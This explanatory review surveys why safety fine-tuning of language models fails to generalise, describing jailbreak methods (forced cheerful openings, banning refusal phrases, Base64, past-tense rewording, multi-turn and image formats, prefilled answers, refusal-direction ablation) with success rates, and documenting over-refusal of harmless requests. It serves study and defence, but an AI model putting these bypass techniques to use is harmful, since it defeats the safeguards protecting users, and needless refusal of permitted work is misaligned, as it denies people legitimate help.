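# Why safety fine-tuning of language models fails to generalise, how harmful responses go undetected, and what makes red-teaming reliable

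## What is safety fine-tuning, and how is it tested?

Safety fine-tuning is training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. Developers do it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language and general knowledge. They then test the result by red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make the system fail in order to find and assess its weaknesses. Much of what the testers find goes back into training, so the same prompts and graders are often used both to train a model and to test it. This overlap causes many of the difficulties in the field.

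### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, developers feed it an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the model's prediction errors. This takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is called a base model. Because pretraining aims only at prediction, a base model given a question about making a poison will tend to continue with whatever text usually follows such a question, even if it is dangerous.

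In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, developers pair requests with answers they would like to see and train the model on the pairs, which makes similar answers more likely. People can write the answers, but models now supply many of them. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave a reasoning model safety-related requests, each with the company's written policy attached, and recorded its answers. A second model removed the unsafe ones. The team then trained on the remaining answers, paired with the original requests but not the policy, so that the model being trained would learn to follow the policy without being shown it.

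Developers then train the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and developers commonly train a separate preference model to predict those ratings. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Human feedback can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically flawed (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *Second Key Update*), and the language model learns from those flaws too.

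Models can also do the rating. Yuan and colleagues used automated scorers that marked each answer separately for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), both from 0 to 1, and set the reward at *r* = *h* × *s*. In a made-up example, a complete set of dangerous instructions might get *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare apology might get *h* = 0.2 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.2, and an apology that also suggests a safe alternative might reach 0.6. Training pushes the model towards the last of these, but only if the safety marks are right. If the scorer wrongly gave the dangerous instructions *s* = 1, they would earn the full reward of 1.

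The simplest refusal is a reply such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Earlier safety training taught models to choose between such a reply and full compliance. Yuan and colleagues trained theirs to choose among a direct answer, a safe completion (general guidance without the operational detail) and a refusal that suggests other sources of help. OpenAI built this approach into GPT-5 in 2025 and still reports safe completion rates for its 2026 models. The change makes grading harder. Testers could once roughly count refusals by searching for apologies, but now a person or an automated grader has to read the answer and decide whether its detail would help someone do harm.

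### From a finite set of examples to every request

A safety-tuned model generalises if it behaves as it was trained to, even when inputs differ from its training examples. No training set includes every kind of request users will send. Users also write in other languages, place requests inside longer documents, present them as fiction, split them across several conversations, or give instructions to a model that can browse the web and run programs. Researchers call this difference between training inputs and the inputs a model receives in use a distribution shift.

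A finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Suppose every harmful request in the training set is a blunt English sentence about weapons or drugs. A model could fit those examples by refusing when a reply would do harm, or equally well by refusing whenever certain English words appear. The two rules give the same results on the training set but different results on new inputs. The word-based rule lets through a harmful request in another language, and it blocks a programmer who asks how to kill a process on a computer. The second mistake is called over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

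Better labels alone would not fix this. Bengio and colleagues note that even models with a perfect learning signal can fail to generalise to every unseen context. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, and people searching for jailbreaks are largely looking for contexts where that training fails to generalise.

### The train, test and retrain cycle

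Developers look for these failures and try to repair them in a cycle with four steps.

1. Testers send the model requests meant to make it fail, and keep its responses.
2. A judge decides which responses are harmful. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) or a general language model with a set of instructions.
3. The labelled failures become training data. Developers pair the request with a better answer, or use the judge's marks as a reward, and train the model again.
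4. A judge scores the new model on old or new attacks. The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which the judge marks the model as having complied. What counts as one success varies from study to study.

People did much of this work by hand at first. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how its staff review red-team findings, decide whether each one breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, and turn the usable data into automated tests for later models. By July 2026, OpenAI had automated much more of the loop. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned by playing against a group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for causing valid failures, and the defenders earned them for resisting the attacks and still finishing their tasks. OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. This work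 concerned prompt injection rather than harmful requests as such, but the cycle is the same. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material such as a web page or an email to divert a model from its job. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which is strong evidence that it resists the attacker that helped to train it, but much weaker evidence that it would resist attackers that use other methods.

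The whole cycle depends on the judge, and automated judges are now common. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined 23 red-teaming resources and related tools and found AI scorers in more than half. None of the tools offered explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and none of their documentation discussed how reliable the AI scores were. Researchers have since measured the errors of many such judges (see "How often are automated judges wrong, and can the errors be corrected?"). An invented example shows how an error spreads.

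Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot that must never give away who committed the murder in a detective novel. The shop tests it with 1,000 questions and uses a language model as the judge. The judge flags replies that name the murderer but misses those that only describe her (for example, as "the sister who inherits the house"). Of the 1,000 replies, 60 name her and 40 describe her, so the judge flags 60 of the 100 spoilers. The shop's engineers replace those 60 with answers that don't reveal the murderer, then train the chatbot on all 1,000 replies as examples of good behaviour, including the 40 spoilers the judge missed. The retrained chatbot never names the murderer, but it describes her in 80 replies out of 1,000. The judge flags none of them, so the reported failure rate falls from 6% to zero, while the true rate falls from 10% to 8%.

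Those 40 missed spoilers are false negatives, which are harmful responses judged harmless. The judge can also produce false positives, which are harmless responses judged harmful. If it flags every mention of the detective, the chatbot learns to refuse harmless questions about him, and the judge then counts each refusal as a success. Asking another 10,000 questions wouldn't reveal either kind of mistake if the same judge marks the answers, though a customer who had read the novel would notice both at once.

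### Fixed benchmarks, red-team exercises and threat models

A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks. For safety, it is typically a list of harmful requests, sometimes already wrapped in known jailbreaks, and a way of scoring the replies. Anyone can run it on another model and compare the scores. A red-team exercise is open-ended. Testers adjust their approach based on the model's replies, and may end up trying attacks nobody had thought to list. CSET notes that benchmark tools rely on static data, so they may miss how a system behaves over several turns of conversation. It adds that the tools cannot include new attacks until a developer updates them, and that nobody is updating many of them.

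In practice developers use both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that use a fixed set of adversarial prompts, which attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data, so these tests check generalisation directly. OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison with older models favours Astra, because the prompts were designed to beat the older ones. The company also ran adaptive tests, in which the attacker reads each answer and changes its method over several turns. Astra got credit only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all of a given number of attempts. It improved on earlier models in these tests too, against held-out attackers that differed considerably from those used in training.

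A test result means little without a threat model, which states who might misuse the system, for what, and with what skill, access and time. CSET compares this to a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears someone who might persuade an employee to open the door. If the team fails with lockpicks, the bank has some evidence that the vault is safe from burglars, but almost none that its employees would resist persuasion. Similarly, an hour of failed attempts by amateurs doesn't show that a chatbot would withstand a chemist with a month to try. The strength of a red-team exercise depends largely on how closely the testers match the people in the threat model ("What distinguishes a strong red-team exercise from a weak one?").

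### Safety training and the filters around it

Safety fine-tuning changes the model itself, but the products people use usually have other protections too, so a test result may be due to either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers: refusals trained into the model, system-level safety classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of misuse.

Filters of this kind are separate programs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks what the user sends and one that checks the model's answer as it streams out. Either can block the exchange. The developers trained both on synthetic examples they generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), checks each answer in the context of the conversation, because an answer can look harmless on its own. It also saves computing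 power by running the check that needs more computation only on content that a first check has flagged.

Like any judge, a filter produces false positives and false negatives, and it goes through the same cycle of attack and retraining. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked OpenAI's safeguards, it produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says some of these reports led it to retrain its classifiers, not the language model they protect.

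Readers of a test report first need to know which layers were switched on. If a filter blocks a request, the test doesn't show whether the model would have refused it. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra without the production filters, so the results reflect the model's own training. They probably understate how hard the finished product is to misuse, and they don't measure how well the filters work.

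### Two studies from 2022

Current methods owe a good deal to two 2022 papers, both about models far weaker than today's. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind and New York University, used one model to write test questions for another, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). The first model wrote half a million questions from little more than the prompt "List of questions to ask someone". The chatbot answered them, and a smaller classifier marked 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

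When Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for provoking offensive answers, the rate of offensive answers rose above 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept asking versions of one question that worked, "What would you do if nobody could see you?" A high success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker has found many different weaknesses. Perez and colleagues also warned that a flawed classifier could miss whole kinds of failure. Lowering the threshold for calling an answer offensive would catch more failures but also produce more false alarms.

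In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make models of three sizes behave badly in conversation, and collected 38,961 attacks. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The team used the choices from attacks on one large model to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. They then used the same preference model to score how harmful the replies were.

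The two available measures disagreed on whether larger models trained with reinforcement learning were harder to attack. They were according to the preference model's scores, but the workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear difference by size. Ganguli and colleagues noted that they had trained these models to do well on the preference model's measure, so a good score was to be expected. The human ratings also had limited reliability. Three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 transcripts, and their agreement with the original workers on a five-point scale was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised agreement only to 0.49.

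The collection of 38,961 attacks also included none that asked the model to play a malevolent character. When Anthropic's own staff tried this informally, they found that the model trained with reinforcement learning would produce offensive and harmful text.

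## Why does a model refuse a request in one form and comply with it in another?

The kind of role play that Anthropic's staff tried informally in 2022 soon became a popular way to jailbreak ChatGPT, and users shared many other tricks on social media. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave two explanations for why these tricks work. The first, competing objectives, is that a prompt can make the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that the model can understand kinds of input that its safety training never covered. Many later studies build on these explanations, though *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and adds that researchers still don't fully understand why safeguards fail.

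### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a user can write a prompt in which these aims conflict. Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 to begin its reply with a cheerful sentence of agreement and then answer a harmful question. The instruction about the opening is harmless by itself, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the cheerful sentence, pretraining makes an answer more likely than a refusal, because people rarely agree enthusiastically and then decline.

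To test whether the content of the opening mattered, the team replaced it with "Hello!". GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful prompts with the cheerful opening, 6% with the greeting and 3% without any attack. A different attack, which forbade common refusal phrases, got answers to 25% of the prompts, but to none when the team reversed its rules. These numbers are small (22% of 32 prompts is seven), but both comparisons suggest that the content of an attack matters.

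Wei and colleagues also argue that the training method itself limits safety. The reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT, on which OpenAI based GPT-4, includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model and a term that rewards predicting ordinary text. They argue that safety training therefore sacrifices some safety to keep the model close to the base model, and that a bigger model or more data would not remove this trade-off. Their argument shows that these goals conflict, but not how large the conflict has to be, since developers can change the weight of each term.

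The main example of mismatched generalisation is Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 probably learned to read Base64 from its pretraining data, but its safety training probably didn't include harmful requests written in it. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the prompts. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't decode the request. Wei and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model can widen the gap between what it understands and what it has learned to refuse. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't read Base64, for example, will miss a harmful request written in it.

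The strongest attacks combined the two ideas. One combination worked on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 81% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. An attacker free to choose among 28 methods would have succeeded on all 32 prompts, and on at least 96% of a further 317 that the team had not looked at while designing the attacks. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, and it also refused a harmless request under those attacks. Still, at least one other method worked on it for every prompt. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested whether techniques that a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination. It reports that they can, and takes this as evidence of mismatched generalisation.

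Wei and colleagues could not see how the companies had trained these models, so their evidence for the causes is indirect. Adding training examples could help distinguish the two explanations. If a model fails because its safety training lacked a certain form of request, adding examples of that form should largely solve the problem, but they should help less if the model fails because its objectives conflict.

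### Putting a request in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a much simpler change than encoding the request. They took 100 harmful requests in ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about how people did such things in the past. They allowed 20 rewrites per request and counted the attack as successful if any rewrite got an unsafe answer. They then repeated the experiment in the future tense. The table gives success rates according to one judge, GPT-4.

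| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |

Part of the increase comes from allowing twenty attempts, but a single past-tense rewrite worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. The measured rate also depends on the judge. With Llama-3 70B as judge, the past-tense rate fell to 65% for GPT-4o and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still far above the rates for direct requests.

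For most of the models, the past-tense attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking and fraud, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more words that are often enough to trigger a refusal. This fits a model that has partly learned to refuse certain words, as in the example of the programmer who wants to kill a process. They suggest that the past tense may work better than the future tense because the training data contains more harmful requests phrased as future or hypothetical events, or because models treat questions about history as more innocent.

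The second reason points to a weakness in the experiment, because a question about how people once did something is not quite the same as a request for instructions, and a historian could reasonably ask it. The answers are failures because they contain usable detail. A model that gave a historical outline without such detail would have behaved well. The o1 models came closer to this, as many of their answers counted as successful attacks but were vaguer and less useful to an attacker. Summaries of their reasoning often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the models answered anyway because it concerned the past.

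The two researchers also tried to fix the problem by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, mixed with ordinary conversations. They then tested it on the other 50 requests. When refusals made up 5% of the training examples, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero. The model had learned to refuse past-tense requests it had never seen, as mismatched generalisation predicts. However, it also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. When refusals made up 2% of the training examples, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests. The experiment doesn't show whether training on the past tense helps against any other rewording.

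### Requests with the same meaning in another form

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test by trying to hold meaning constant. It pairs inputs that make the same request in different forms, such as one message and the same text split over several messages. A system passes for a given kind of pairing if a safe response to one version guarantees a safe response to the other. This removes the objection about history questions, because any difference in the result must come from the form.

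To test conversations, the team built 24,816 inputs from 4,136 harmful instructions and ran them on GPT, Claude 3 and Llama 3 models. Attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time on average in a single message and 24.1% when spread over several. But the attacks that worked in one form were often different from those that worked in the other. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several messages and 8.3% only as a single message, so fixing one form would have left many failures in the other.

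The gaps were wider when requests were shown as pictures of text. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 3% of typed requests and to 72% of the same requests shown as words in a single image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 1% of typed requests and 0% of those in a single plain image, but to 25% when the words were spread over several images. The scoring was lenient, since any harmful content in any of three runs counted as a successful attack, but the same rule applied to every form.

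Results for less widely used languages were mixed. Welsh makes up 0.012% and Tamil 0.047% of Common Crawl, a web archive that developers often use for pretraining, against 43% for English. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 24% of requests in Welsh, 8% in Tamil and 10% in English. GPT-4o mini went from 9% in English to 18% in Welsh and 28% in Tamil. The two Gemini 1.5 models gave no harmful answers in Welsh or Tamil, compared with 2% and 3% in English. Broomfield and colleagues credit Gemini with exceptionally strong defences, but the scoring can't fully separate refusal from confusion, because a reply that misses the point also counts as harmless. Across the board, the models properly understood only about 45% of the Welsh and Tamil text requests. A model is therefore less dangerous in a language it handles poorly than in one it handles well but has had little refusal training in. If so, the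 risk could rise for a while as a model's Welsh improves.

The team's proposed defence also tests why the attacks work. Before answering an unusual input, GPT-4o rewrote it as a plain English instruction. If it refused the plain version, the system returned that refusal, and otherwise GPT-4o answered the original. The defence cut the success rate of the two kinds of image attack that had worked best against GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, but raised wrongful refusals of harmless inputs from 13% to 17%. GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the refusing, so it could work out what these inputs meant and refuse the same requests in plain English, yet it did not refuse them as images. This is among the clearest evidence for mismatched generalisation, at least for the inputs tested.

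Unusual formats can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of those presented in the altered image formats. Broomfield and colleagues suspect that ciphers appear more often in safety training than in ordinary text, so a model learns to associate the format itself with harm.

### Refusing harm and recognising it

A model that reliably refuses to write something harmful may still fail to recognise it. In *SG-Bench*, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful requests, presented as three tasks. In the first, the model responded to the request. In the second, it was told to put harmlessness first and choose the better of two replies, one harmful and one a refusal. In the third, it judged whether a given reply was safe.

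GPT-4 Turbo gave no harmful answers to plain requests, but it chose the wrong one of two replies 6% of the time and misjudged safety 15% of the time. Llama-3 8B gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests, chose the wrong reply 66% of the time and misjudged safety 43% of the time. Mou and colleagues attribute this to training data that rewards safe answers but does not teach models to recognise harm in other tasks.

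That explanation is probably too simple. Llama-3 8B failed 66% of the time, while picking between the two replies at random would fail only half the time, which suggests a problem with the task as well as a lack of knowledge. Three worked examples in the prompt reduced its failure rate to 23%. Some models also refused to do the task, and the benchmark counted each refusal as a failure. Refusals accounted for 14 percentage points of Llama-2 13B's 32% failure rate. Asking a model to reason before choosing often raised the failure rate, from 4% to 14% for Claude 3 Haiku. The result also matters for choosing judges, because a model's own good behaviour is weak evidence that it will mark other models' answers correctly.

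All of these tests examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Similar gaps appear when a model moves from conversation to using tools ("What makes safety training poor, and what makes it carry over better?"). Researchers with access to a model's internals have studied what safety training changes there.

### Shallow safety alignment

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the request and the answer so far. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) studied at which steps safety training changes these probabilities. They call a model "aligned" after it has had safety training.

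They took 330 harmful instructions and wrote out a harmful answer to each with the help of a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then showed each answer, one token at a time, to an aligned model and to its base model. At every position they compared the two sets of probabilities for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*(*t*) ln [*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)]

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that the aligned model assigns to token *t*, *q*(*t*) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the two models assign the same probabilities, *D* is zero. Suppose only two openings are possible, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". The aligned model gives them 98% and 2%, and the base model 30% and 70%, so *D* is about 1.09. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model might give two candidate words 60% and 40%, and the base model 55%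 and 45%, so *D* is only about 0.005.

The real models, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, showed the same pattern, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. If something gets the aligned model past its usual opening, the model continues much as the base model would.

The opening of a reply has such influence because text that begins as a refusal normally continues as one. On the 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2 7B's base model, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. The rate fell to 16.4% when Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I cannot", and to 2.1% when they started it with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore get most of its apparent benefit by making a few opening words more likely, and the aligned Llama-2 model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize"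 in 96.1% of cases.

Neither of the usual training steps corrects this. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example answers, and they don't naturally write half a harmful reply before refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever begins a harmful answer, so it gets almost no feedback on how to continue from one. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that assigns a probability of 0 to the first token of a harmful answer and a probability of 1 to the rest once the answer has started. The probability of the whole answer is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model looks perfectly safe until someone supplies the first token. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) focuses on the strength of the training signal, and argues that gradients, which determine how the network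 is adjusted, concentrate unevenly and leave safety behaviour systematically undertrained.

If a service lets users write the start of the model's answer, they can use this to elicit harmful responses. Llama-2 7B Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40. The cheerful opening that Wei and colleagues requested from GPT-4 has a similar effect, but the model writes that opening itself.

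#### Training models to recover

To deepen the training, Qi and colleagues made 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. In half of the training samples, the harmful answer ran for up to 100 tokens before the refusal, and in the other half the refusal came at once. They also included ordinary requests paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its other abilities.

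| Attack on Llama-2 7B Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Performance on general benchmarks barely changed. Divergence from the base model increased at later tokens, as the team had intended, but greater divergence doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Attack success rates are the better measure of safety, and they fell most for the attack that the new examples directly resemble. The optimised string still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests.

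Qi and colleagues' second remedy concerns customers who fine-tune a model on their own data, which can remove its safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the customer's examples. The new method weakens that pressure once a token has become more likely than it was in the original aligned model. If a token is now ρ times as likely as it was, the signal has a weight of

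*w* = 2 / (1 + ρ^β)

The team set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If fine-tuning has made a token 100 times more likely, its weight at the third position is about 0.0002, so further training hardly changes its probability. At the fiftieth position the weight is 0.77, so the model can keep learning.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2 7B Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. Fine-tuning with the constraint raised it to only 4.6%. The constrained model learned harmless tasks almost as well, although it scored 37.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is further evidence that the opening tokens matter, because the constraint protects little else. The constraint is useful to a company that runs fine-tuning as a service, but someone who has downloaded the model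 can fine-tune without it.

### How training separates harmful requests from harmless ones

The opening words depend on what the model has computed from the request before it begins to write. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this computation in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They trained a small model on an artificial language so that they could control exactly what it saw. Each input combines a task with an object to perform it on, and whether the input is harmful depends on both. In English terms, designing a bomb is harmful, but designing a bicycle or giving the history of bombs is not.

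Jain and colleagues trained small models on this language, applied three methods of safety fine-tuning, and compared the weights before and after fine-tuning. Each layer of the network uses a grid of weights (its adjustable numbers), *W*, to turn its input into a new set of numbers called activations. Safety fine-tuning changes the grid to *W* + Δ*W*. They found that Δ*W* was small, and that it had a strong effect on harmful inputs and almost none on harmless ones. It also pushed the activations mostly in directions that the original weights could not produce.

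Suppose, for example, that a layer's activations consist of two numbers. The original layer can change only the first, and it gives both the bicycle request and the bomb request activations of (3, 0). Safety training adds a small change that affects the second number. The bicycle request now gives (3, 0.1) and the bomb request gives (3, 4), so later layers can learn to refuse whenever the second number is high. The original layer has lost nothing, so the model can still design things, and it refuses only when the added change makes the second number high.

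In the experiments, harmful and harmless inputs formed separate clusters, and stronger training moved the clusters further apart. The team found similar clusters in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 ordinary English instructions. To test cause and effect, they scaled up the change, Δ*W*. For models trained by supervised fine-tuning, this made jailbreaks harder without harming performance on safe inputs.

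Successful jailbreaks landed near the harmless cluster. Δ*W* had little effect on them, so in the made-up case they would give something like (3, 0.2). This held for attacks that combined a harmful task with a harmless one, to imitate competing objectives, and for attacks that used a form of task missing from the safety training, to imitate mismatched generalisation. Both causes that Wei and colleagues named could therefore lead to the same internal result in these models.

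Jain and colleagues analysed only the attacks that had worked, so their finding describes how a successful jailbreak looks inside the model but doesn't predict which rewording will succeed. The attacks also came from the artificial language, where each input had a clear label, but reasonable people disagree about how to label many real requests.

### One refusal direction or several

The second number in the made-up example is a simple case of a direction in the space of activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a direction in 13 open models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction:

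*r* = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

They did this at every layer and at several positions between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether *r* causes refusal or only accompanies it. When they removed the part of the activations that lay along *r*, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added *r*, the models refused harmless ones. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. They also found that the optimised strings some attackers add to requests work partly by suppressing *r*.

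One result in the same study suggests that refusal doesn't depend only on *r*. With *r* permanently removed, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests in a standard test, but to only 4.4% when it was also given the developers' default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines. Qwen 72B showed no such difference. Arditi and colleagues investigated and thought that the wording of the prompts could not fully explain why the models differed, and that model families may respond differently to system instructions.

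*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two later studies that found more than one relevant direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found multidimensional cones in which any direction can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness, found at the user's instruction, from one for refusal, found just after it, and could change one without changing the other. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal dropped although the model still represented the request as harmful.

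*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety, lack of ability, or an unclear request. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related ones were more alike than the others. Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing both correct refusals and over-refusal. The proposed explanation is that all refusals share a core, and each kind also has specific features that mostly affect its style. Removing one direction also left other components of refusal in place. This makes the 2024 result less surprising, because a direction that includes the shared core can work as a switch for refusal in general, even though a single direction doesn't fully describe what the model has learned.

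*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the refusal direction to study responses to WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. The study calculated the direction for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured how closely the activations for each question lined up with it. As the title indicates, requiring a single letter as the answer suppresses refusal. This fits the competing-objectives explanation, because a single letter leaves no room for an apology. It also makes such tests harder to interpret, since a model that answers a dangerous question with "B" might have refused to explain the same thing in sentences.

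### Do these explanations compete?

Most of these accounts describe different stages of one process. Wei and colleagues describe the training, in which safety examples cover a narrower range than pretraining and sometimes conflict with it. Jain and colleagues describe how the trained model classifies a request, Arditi and colleagues the signal that turns this classification into a refusal, and Qi and colleagues the words that follow. A past-tense request might fail to produce a strong refusal signal, in which case the reply opens helpfully and little in the later tokens stops it. An instruction to begin the reply cheerfully can have the same result even if the model has classified the request correctly.

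The base model also connects the first and last stages. Reinforcement learning often penalises a model for moving away from the base model, and changing a few opening words makes replies look safe with little penalty. If this is why training mostly changes those words, shallow alignment results partly from competing objectives. Qi and colleagues don't test this link directly, and say shallow alignment doesn't explain every weakness.

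The accounts disagree on one point, which is whether a model that complies with a jailbreak still represents the request as harmful. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model processes a successful jailbreak as if it were safe. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. The behavioural studies give some support to the second view. Mentions of possible harm sometimes appeared in the o1 models' reasoning before they answered, and GPT-4o refused plain English versions of the inputs it had just complied with. The first view may still be right for other attacks. A model that has hardly learned to read a cipher probably doesn't detect the harm in a request written in it, and the small models in the artificial language could do their task without representing harm separately from refusal.

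If a model fails to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form, it needs training on more forms, or a step that translates the request into a familiar one. If it recognises the harm but its refusal signal is too weak, training on more forms may help less than training it to stop partway through an answer, as in the recovery examples. The tense experiment favours the first remedy for changes of tense, and the experiment with supplied openings favours the second when the start of the answer is supplied. No study here tried both remedies on the same rewordings, which would be the most direct way to compare them.

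### From small open models to frontier models

Examining a model's internals requires access to its weights, so the studies that did this used models that anyone can download. Qi and colleagues used models of about 7 billion parameters, Jain and colleagues used models of that size and far smaller ones, and Arditi and colleagues used models of up to 72 billion. Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on the strongest commercial models because the developers keep the weights private.

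Three results suggest that at least some of the findings carry over to other models. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in models of every size they tried, across a fortyfold range and two styles of training. The behavioural failures that the internal accounts are meant to explain appeared in leading commercial models, from GPT-4 in 2023 to o1 in 2024. In 2026, researchers still found directions that control refusal in newer open models such as Qwen3-8B.

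The theories from 2023 and 2024 may fit newer models less well. GPT-5 and its successors learned to give safe partial answers as well as refusals, so a stock apology may no longer distinguish an aligned model from its base model as sharply. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they reply, which gives them a chance to notice harm they would miss if they answered immediately. In o1, this did not stop the past-tense attack, although it made the answers less useful. GPT-6 Astra's better results against held-out attackers are evidence of real generalisation, which none of those theories ruled out.

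An attack's success rate can change sharply from one model to the next. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a set of optimised strings from older research, using Llama-3 70B as the judge. The strings worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to OpenAI's newer GPT-4o. By the same judge, the success rate of the past-tense attack, which nobody had yet published, rose from 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 65% on GPT-4o.

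## What makes safety training poor, and what makes it carry over better?

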